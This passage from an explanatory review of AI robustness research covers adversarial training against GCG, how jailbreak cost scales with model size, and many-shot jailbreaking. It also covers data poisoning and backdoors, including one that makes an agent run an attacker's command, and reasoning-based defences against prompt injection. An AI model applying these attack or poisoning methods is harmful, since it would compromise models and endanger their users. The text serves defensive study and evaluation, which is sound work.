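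4. Train the model on these examples and save a copy for testing.
5. Strengthen the attack slightly and begin the next round.

The first round had 200 attacked examples and 800 ordinary ones, and by the fourth round 80% were attacked. After that, the pool held more attacked examples than the model could use in one round, so the researchers sampled recent and high-loss attacks more often. They also increased the strength of the attack, GCG, from 8 steps per example at the start to 64 at the end, because otherwise it would soon have found almost nothing that fooled the model. They trained the largest Pythia model for five rounds and the smallest for sixty, so that each size used a similar amount of compute.

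Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training had made image classifiers less accurate. The training also took little compute compared with pretraining. On the spam task, 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining was enough to reduce the success rate of attacks at one budget from 50% to under 10%.

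Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute in total, because generating attacks and training on them both take more computation when the model is bigger. Large models that started with an advantage kept it, but the training did not widen it.

### Attacks that were missing from training

Developers seldom know which attack they will face, so the researchers also tested models on attacks not used in training. Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on random strings was much less effective against GCG. It reduced GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and by even less for larger ones.

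The position of the string mattered more. During training it always came at the end of the text. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. Size therefore helped the models generalise a little further from the attacks they had seen, but no model of any size reliably resisted a string at the beginning of the text. The researchers ran this last test only once because it was expensive, but KataGo failed in a similar way at Go, where it learned to stop one form of the ring attack and still lost to its variants.

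### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

A = k × Dˢ

where D is the defender's compute, A is the attacker's, and k is a constant for each model size. If s is 1, doubling D doubles A, and the success rate stays at 2% when both sides double their spending. If s is less than 1, the attacker gains.

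Suppose s is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. If the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much compute as before. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender must use four times as much, and to raise it tenfold, a hundred times as much. The slope was below 1 for every Pythia model in the plot, and lower still when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered.

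This calculation holds model size fixed. A larger model has a higher k, which moves its whole line upwards. Suppose a developer switches to a model with three times the k and also spends four times as much on adversarial training. The attacker must then spend 3 × 4^0.5 = 6 times as much. In general, if the defender's spending grows by a factor g, the attacker's must grow by more than that when k rises by a factor of more than g^(1−s), which is 2 in this example.

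The lines for larger Pythia models lie higher, and the researchers conclude from this that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates from models with fewer than 12 billion parameters and assumes that the upward shift continues at sizes the study didn't test. The defender's compute also excludes pretraining the larger model, which is reasonable only if the developer would have built that model anyway. The attacker's compute is for attacking one text, while the defender trains the model once for all texts. An attacker who found a single string that works on many texts would also need that compute only once.

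Most of the study's evidence comes from classifiers, so it applies most directly to spam filters and safeguard classifiers. The researchers did not adversarially train any chat model, and the largest Qwen2.5 model they adversarially trained had 7 billion parameters. They also point out that more efficient ways of finding attacks during training, or additional defences, could improve the slope for defenders.

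### The cost of attacking larger chat models

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to chat models. Jailbreak studies usually limit the number of tries, although one try may take hundreds of times as much computation as another. Computer security researchers have long measured how much work an attacker must do to break a system, and this study measured it for jailbreaks by counting operations. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations. Each step of the GCG attack runs the target on 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient. A template attack disguises the request with one of eight ready-made templates and runs the target once. A third attack, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite the request after each failure.

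They ran these attacks on three sizes of Qwen2.5 with 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average compute used per request, in trillions of operations, by the time an attack had succeeded on half of the requests. It also gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within ten steps.

| Attack | Compute, 0.5 billion parameters | Compute, 7 billion | Success, 0.5 billion | Success, 7 billion |
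|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The larger model took about 20 times as much compute to attack with GCG but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Both ratios depend on the compute needed to run the models as well as on the target's resistance. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes far more compute even if the model is no harder to fool, and this explains much of the 20-fold increase. Each template attempt also runs a judge model of fixed size, so the total compute rises less with the target's size. The success rates are easier to interpret, and they show a moderate gain in robustness against GCG and almost none against templates, which a sensible attacker would try first because they take less compute.

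An attacker can also develop the attack on a smaller model, which takes less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them against Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger one. The strings worked on 15% of requests, and further optimisation on the small model soon stopped helping.

Training could affect robustness more than size does. The same researchers tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of its training. Templates succeeded within ten tries on 50% of requests after training on example conversations, 67% after training on preferences between replies, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer who tests an intermediate version could therefore considerably overestimate the robustness of the final model it releases.

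### Conflicting results on size

The benefit looks larger across a wider range of sizes. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested twelve models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on 400 harmful requests, first in plain wording and then inside published jailbreak prompts. With the jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 70.8% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 51.2% at 7 billion parameters and 12.6% at 72 billion. In Meta's Llama series, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion.

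The jailbreak prompts multiplied the odds of success by about 6 to 18 for every model, large or small. Large models look much safer in percentage points mainly because they start from a lower success rate. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate rose from 1.8% with plain requests to 12.6% with jailbreak prompts, so a developer who had tested only plain requests would have missed most of the risk.

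Size did not predict the success rate well across different families. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a success rate of 25.4%, compared with 41.0% for Mixtral, which has 47 billion. The trend within families is also less certain because Pal ran the small models himself in compressed form and used hosting services for the large ones, and because the large Llama model was from a different generation than the small ones. The prompts were a static attack, so the results don't show how larger models would do against an adaptive one.

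*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 250 prompts for each. Larger models tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The paper's conclusion that size does not predict robustness is too strong. With only seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

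The study's judging is also provisional. The main judge, another language model, counted partly harmful replies as successes, and nobody had yet checked its verdicts properly against human ones. It gave two Llama models of the same size success rates of 17.2% and 18.4%. A second judge, which looked for refusal phrases, gave them 16.8% and 40.8%. That larger gap came largely from the second judge's errors, which included failing to recognise refusals written with curly apostrophes.

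In *JailBound* (2026), mid-sized models were the most vulnerable in three series. The most vulnerable model had 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma, Google's open series. So even within Qwen2.5, which several of these studies used, the trend depends on the attack and on which sizes the researchers include.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Attackers can use better models too, which comparisons with a fixed attack leave out. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them as attackers, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured models' ability by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects.

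More capable models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder to attack. Success depended on the gap in capability between attacker and target. For each target, the log-odds of success rose roughly linearly with the attacker's lead, so the success rate followed an S-shaped curve. That rate fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

If this pattern holds, a person who doesn't improve will have less and less success against new models. But a system that stays in use unchanged will become easier to attack as open models improve, even if it was robust at release. The forecast for people is weaker because it represents a human attacker by a single exam score of about 90%. Ability also doesn't fully explain the results, since four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict, probably because of heavy safety tuning, while later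 Llama releases did not.

Some attacks work better on more capable models because they exploit those models' abilities. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) describes an attack that uses contrasting questions and the model's own reasoning to draw out harmful content. Its success rate was, on average, 8 to 12 percentage points higher against the larger models in a family. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), which studies attacks that manipulate a model's context, also found that success increased with size in most families, with Llama 3 as the exception. A developer who tests only attacks that become less effective as models grow will miss this kind, though neither result means that larger models are weaker overall.

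### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-studied weakness of this kind came with longer context windows. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and the longest grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. Longer windows let users give a model whole books or large programs. They also let an attacker fill the prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. This attack is called many-shot jailbreaking, and each invented exchange is a "shot".

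Many-shot jailbreaking exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. A model that sees a few English words with their French translations will translate the next word, and it may likewise continue a pattern of harmful answers. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's leading model in 2023, but that 256 worked consistently on several kinds of harmful request. The examples didn't have to match the topic of the final question as long as they were varied.

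The researchers measured the probability P that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply after n examples. On average,

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side, −log P, is large when the harmful reply is very unlikely and falls towards zero as the reply becomes certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly −log P falls as examples are added, and K is its floor. Suppose K is 0, α is 0.5 and the reply begins with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Four times as many examples halve −log P, which raises the probability to its square root, 1 in 100. Another fourfold increase raises it to about 1 in 10. An attack that almost never works with few examples can therefore become practical with a longer prompt.

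Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones had a higher α and needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of success. The larger models learned harmful patterns faster, just as they learned harmless ones faster on many ordinary tasks. Ordinary in-context learning followed the same kind of power law as the attack, so the two probably share a mechanism. If they do, it will be hard to remove the weakness without damaging useful in-context learning.

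Ordinary safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged. So did training aimed at this attack, in which the model learned to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten examples. In the illustration above, doubling C would force the attacker to use four times as many examples. That may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, but a longer window would let the attacker fit the extra examples. Combining the attack with another jailbreak reduced the number of examples it needed. Adding a warning before and after the user's text worked much better than safety training, cutting the attack's success rate on one set of requests from 61% to 2% with 205 examples. The researchers did not test whether the warning made the model less useful.

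### Later work on long prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the curve. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included attacks ending in a proper refusal, ordinary conversations and some pattern-learning tasks. They also assumed that the provider strips out the special markers separating the user's turns from the model's, so an attacker has to imitate them. Together, the two measures brought the exponent close to zero on most of their test sets. Attacks with 48 examples almost never worked, and the model could still learn harmless patterns and refused fewer harmless requests than before.

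Their training attacks had up to 65 examples rather than ten, which may explain why they succeeded where the earlier attempt failed. But they tested only one fairly small model, and the earlier results suggest that larger models learn harmful patterns faster. The model's context window was about 8,000 tokens. On one of the test sets the curve still sloped slightly, and they projected that the attack would start working again at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

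Howe and colleagues had asked whether long prompts weaken a model because they contain more examples or because they contain more text. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* by filling prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples of different lengths. For Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the attacks' success rate depended mainly on prompt length. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and worked better against Llama models. Even meaningless filler text worked.

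In these curves, success peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, declined, and rose again near the maximum length, whereas the power law would suggest a steady rise. The early peak appeared only when the prompt also contained an instruction that encouraged misbehaviour. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context window was nearly full. Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks on 50 requests, while Anil and colleagues mainly tracked the probability of particular replies, so the two sets of curves are not directly comparable. Kim and colleagues also did not replicate the earlier finding that varied examples help the attack, possibly because their examples came from public datasets already in the models' training data.

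*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also found that longer prompts helped attackers. Its attack combines a harmful request with long, harmless text written by a model. When the attacker had a large compute budget, lengthening the prompt raised the success rate more than making further attempts did.

Harmless filler is a problem for defences that teach a model to recognise a series of harmful exchanges. Kim and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer's instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The tuned version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. A model that has learned to refuse after 48 harmful exchanges may therefore still comply with a harmful request after a long, harmless text. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test their defence against such text.

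## Data poisoning: whether a larger training set protects a larger model

Data poisoning targets a model's training text, whereas the attacks in the last section target the finished model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of that text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an earlier experiment that set the share at 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, and a common rule is 20 tokens per parameter. If the required share stayed fixed, attacking a model ten times as large would take ten times as many poisoned documents, so the larger training set would protect the model.

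Larger models also learn more from each example, which helps an attacker who poisons the data. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, successfully poisoned models with as few as 100 examples and found larger models more vulnerable. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour from less exposure to poisoned data, although Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. Both studies poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, so they don't show what happens when a model and its pretraining data grow together.

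### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a larger training set protects a larger model from poisoning. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

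The backdoor was harmless. A model was supposed to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a model straight after pretraining. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens) )

T is the number of tokens in the text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random text has a far higher perplexity. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

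With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it worked at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In the charts that Anthropic published, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others, so the smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

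The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each training set that is, and how many such documents an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of it.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
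| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The runs with half and double the data make it possible to separate the effects of data and model size. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

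Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. At all three sizes, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted the curve

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. According to this curve, a hundredfold increase in data, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Other curves would fit the data too, as the researchers warn. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered much more. Lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

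### When the share still matters

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what the model has learned to do after the trigger. If the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour everywhere, all the clean data works against that change. A reader suggested this explanation in a comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post by Draganov, Dur and colleagues about an attack meant to change behaviour everywhere.

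One data poisoning attack makes a model express a positive view of a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, through fine-tuning examples that hardly mention it. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, and the researchers conclude that the share of poisoned examples matters rather than the number. But both datasets were 40% poison, so the comparison shows only that adding more poison at that share didn't strengthen the attack. It doesn't test whether adding clean data to the same 2,000 poisoned examples would weaken it.

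General damage to a model also depends on the share of its training data that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data without planting a backdoor and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a vary with model size and training time. A larger clean dataset should therefore reduce the general harm from a fixed amount of bad text, even if it does not stop a backdoor.

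### From gibberish to harmful actions

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to plant. Souly and colleagues also measured the backdoor before any safety training, which might have removed it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining through later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to train the models as command-line agents, through example conversations, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's machine.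 The researchers ran each request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack when all three were trained on the same amount of poisoned and clean text. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The largest model's rate corresponds to 50.9% per try. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant in the agent's input, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The exact rates are uncertain, since three runs of the middle model with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

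The attack needed far more poisoned data than the gibberish backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. With 2,500, the highest final rate was 1.4%. The 2,500-document result is the fairer comparison with the earlier study, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained about as much text as the earlier study's 250. The experiment can't show whether the harmful behaviour was harder to learn or later training weakened it.

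It also doesn't settle whether the number of documents needed stays constant for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents, the rare trigger and a training set suited to each model's size, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each rate came from a single run, and three runs of the largest model at the higher dose had ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The 250-document figure is therefore good evidence against the idea that more data dilutes a simple backdoor, but it isn't an estimate of how many documents a dangerous one would need.

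### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A model trained on the combined set answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

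Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task (listing numbers) with the trigger (the name), so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to attribute German to the task, which ordinary conversation doesn't include. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule that out. In their simple regression model, the fraction of the hidden behaviour that the trained model shows is

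L = 1 / ( 1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀) )

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 perfectly matching examples. The formula also implies that unrelated data won't help, and in the German experiment general instruction data indeed produced no German answers.

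The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that cheat a grading rule, each paired with an instruction to satisfy the grader. When unrelated questions included that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time after training on the poisoned examples alone, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when only 20% of the training examples were poisoned. The pattern also appeared in Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller Google model, and in a tiny image classifier.

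These results come from fine-tuning small models, and the researchers did not test pretraining. Very large amounts of clean data weakened the backdoor again, once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Poisoned examples in a pretraining set would usually be even sparser. In fine-tuning, though, a developer could train on a suspicious dataset alone, find no backdoor, and then create one by mixing that dataset with clean data.

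### Controlling and filtering the data

Defenders have an advantage against poisoning that they lack against jailbreaks, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. It adds that attackers are limited less by the number of documents than by the difficulty of getting any into a training set.

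Poisoning a training set can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, at about $60. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a text training set. It found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of an open data pipeline. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The actual number of pages may be higher, because the estimate ignores spam protection on the sites.

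The filters removed most pages, whether or not they were poisoned. Pages with natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than poisoned pages. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page over time, but they did not test any of these provenance checks. They did test having a model rewrite the data, which removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

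Filters can fail even when the defender knows about the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 dataset-level defences, and their attack survived them all. For one defence, they told GPT-5-mini the attack's target and method, had it check each example three times and deleted any example it flagged even once. For another, GPT-5-mini paraphrased every answer. This is strong evidence against relying on filters for fine-tuning data. It is weaker evidence about a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining set, because the attacker in these tests controlled a large share of the fine-tuning data.

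### Testing for backdoors

Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on normal command-line tasks and never produced the attacker's command during those tasks. Testing on normal tasks therefore would not reveal the poisoning, so a tester needs a way to search for the unknown trigger.

Researchers have made some progress in detecting backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced phrases close to the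 trigger of a known backdoored model, but none of them activated the backdoor. Such phrases could help an investigator decide where to look, but they don't establish what the backdoor does.

### Further training

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the German-switching backdoor faded slowly in a 6.9-billion-parameter model as they continued pretraining without poison. Training on 2,000 German questions with English answers worked much better, reducing the attack's success almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the attack.

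Those examples taught the opposite of the hidden behaviour, so a developer can create them only after guessing what that behaviour is. The clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiment was not aimed at a specific behaviour, and it barely weakened the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of requests after training on example conversations, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, as well as controlling the data.

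Poison without a trigger was easier to remove, especially from larger models. Graf and colleagues planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. At a 0.1% dose, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the bias, while the largest (1.3 billion) kept about 14%. Hu and colleagues' larger models, by contrast, had stronger backdoors after clean training. The trigger may explain the difference, since fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can correct a general bias, but those conversations seldom contain the phrase that sets off a backdoor.

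## OpenAI's test of longer reasoning as a defence

Adversarial training and data filtering take place before a model is finished, but reasoning models offer a defence that a developer can still adjust after release. Such a model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer, and the developer can let it write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether using more compute in this way makes a model harder to attack. They let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks.

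### Tasks and attacks

Most of the tasks have an unambiguous answer. In the simplest, the model solves a mathematical problem, and the prompt includes a marked block where the attacker can write anything to mislead it. The model has instructions to ignore the block. The attacker wins if the model answers 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Another task imitates web browsing. The model gets a factual question and a web page that contains the answer, but the researchers have inserted instructions in the page to output the word "COMPROMISED".

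Other tasks required more judgement. The researchers tested the model on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark, and relied on what the model had learned about OpenAI's policies in training. They also had a version of o1 classify photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompt | Fills the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour | Tokens |
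| Automated red-teamer | Has a language model revise the attack after each failure | Attempts, up to 25 |
| Soft tokens | Replaces words with optimised lists of numbers | Number of soft tokens, or optimisation steps |
| Web page instructions | Plants commands in a page the model reads | Number of commands |

The many-shot prompt is a static attack, while the automated red-teamer is adaptive. Soft tokens come closer to a worst case than the other attacks, but they require white-box access, so ordinary users of a hosted model could not try them.

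### Reading the grids

Zaremba and colleagues present most results as grids. The defender's reasoning compute increases from left to right on a logarithmic scale, the attacker's effort increases from bottom to top, and the colour of each cell shows the attack success rate. If longer reasoning helps the defender, the success rate falls from left to right along a row, and the boundary between success and failure slopes upwards because the attacker needs more effort to succeed.

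The grids don't show whether the attacker or the defender gains more from the same amount of compute, because they give the attacker's effort in tokens, attempts or steps. Howe and colleagues, by contrast, measured both sides of adversarial training in compute. A developer also does adversarial training only once, whereas longer reasoning takes extra compute on every query, including those from honest users.

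The grids for the automated red-teamer may also exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning. They count the model's reasoning over a whole series of attempts, and the series ends at the first success. If the count is a simple total, it will be low for an attack that succeeds early, whether or not reasoning helps.

### Comparing a request with the rules

A model with time to reason can compare the instructions in a text with its own rules. The paper reproduces one chain of thought in which the model has read 22 examples that each give 42 as the answer to a multiplication problem. The model considers following the pattern, notices that all the examples are inside the block it should ignore, and works out 66 × 53 itself.

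According to Zaremba and colleagues, for longer reasoning to work as a defence, the model must be able to tell instructions from data, someone must have written a rule that covers the case, and the model must know that rule and apply it to an input unlike those in its training. Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps the model apply the rule, but don't address the other conditions. The model is given the rule in the prompt for the arithmetic tasks, but has to remember it for harmful requests.

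OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company teaches its reasoning models to do so. Older methods used written safety rules only to label example answers as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the text itself:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant rules into the prompt and collects answers whose reasoning refers to them.
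3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with rewards from a second model that can see the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes an illicit request in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes it in its chain of thought, reasons through the policy, recognises the trick and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 had both the new training and the longer reasoning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

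Developers can also pass the skill on to a weaker model by training it on reasoning written by a stronger one, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes. In that paper, larger teacher models showed a stronger grasp of safety, so the smaller model's safety probably depends on which model's reasoning it copies.

### Where attacks stopped working

At any fixed prompt length, the many-shot attack's success rate on the arithmetic tasks fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable to this attack. With more reasoning, commands planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings. Longer reasoning helped on nearly all tasks even against soft tokens, but an attacker who could use several of them without restriction soon succeeded almost every time.

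The decline was not always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, at first a little more reasoning made the attack more successful. The researchers' explanation is that a model has to be able to solve the problem before it can multiply the solution by seven.

Longer reasoning also helped against known jailbreaks. The researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 published jailbreaks and scored only the worst tenth of the replies to each request. That score improved almost continuously as reasoning increased.

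In another test, 40 human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried every prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
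| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

People broke the model at every reasoning level, but needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With 20 successes per level, each average has a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value, so the differences among the middle levels could easily be chance, while the difference between the highest and lowest is probably real. The results for prompts reused from other levels slightly overstate the benefit of longer reasoning, because the lowest level was tested only on prompts that had worked against longer reasoning, and the highest only on prompts that had worked against shorter reasoning.

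### Ambiguous policies

Longer reasoning made little difference when the automated red-teamer tried to get the model to comply with harmful requests. The red-teamer succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute, usually by removing any sign of bad intent from the request. For example, it rewrote a question about hiding a dangerous plan as a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer the rewritten question, but the judge compared the answer with the original request and counted it as harmful.

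The researchers saw a similar result when they put requests into the past tense. The many-shot attack then succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording. One of the responses counted as a successful attack was a general account of how people used to get away with plagiarism.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results to a mismatch between the judge and the policy rather than to a lack of robustness. They compare the policy to a law and the model to a court judge, who decides more reliably with more time but can't close a loophole in the law. The comparison fairly describes what reasoning can do, but it is less reassuring to a developer, because an attacker can still use information that the policy allowed the model to give. When the same facts can serve both honest and harmful ends, somebody has to decide what the model may reveal and to whom.

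### Attacks on the reasoning process

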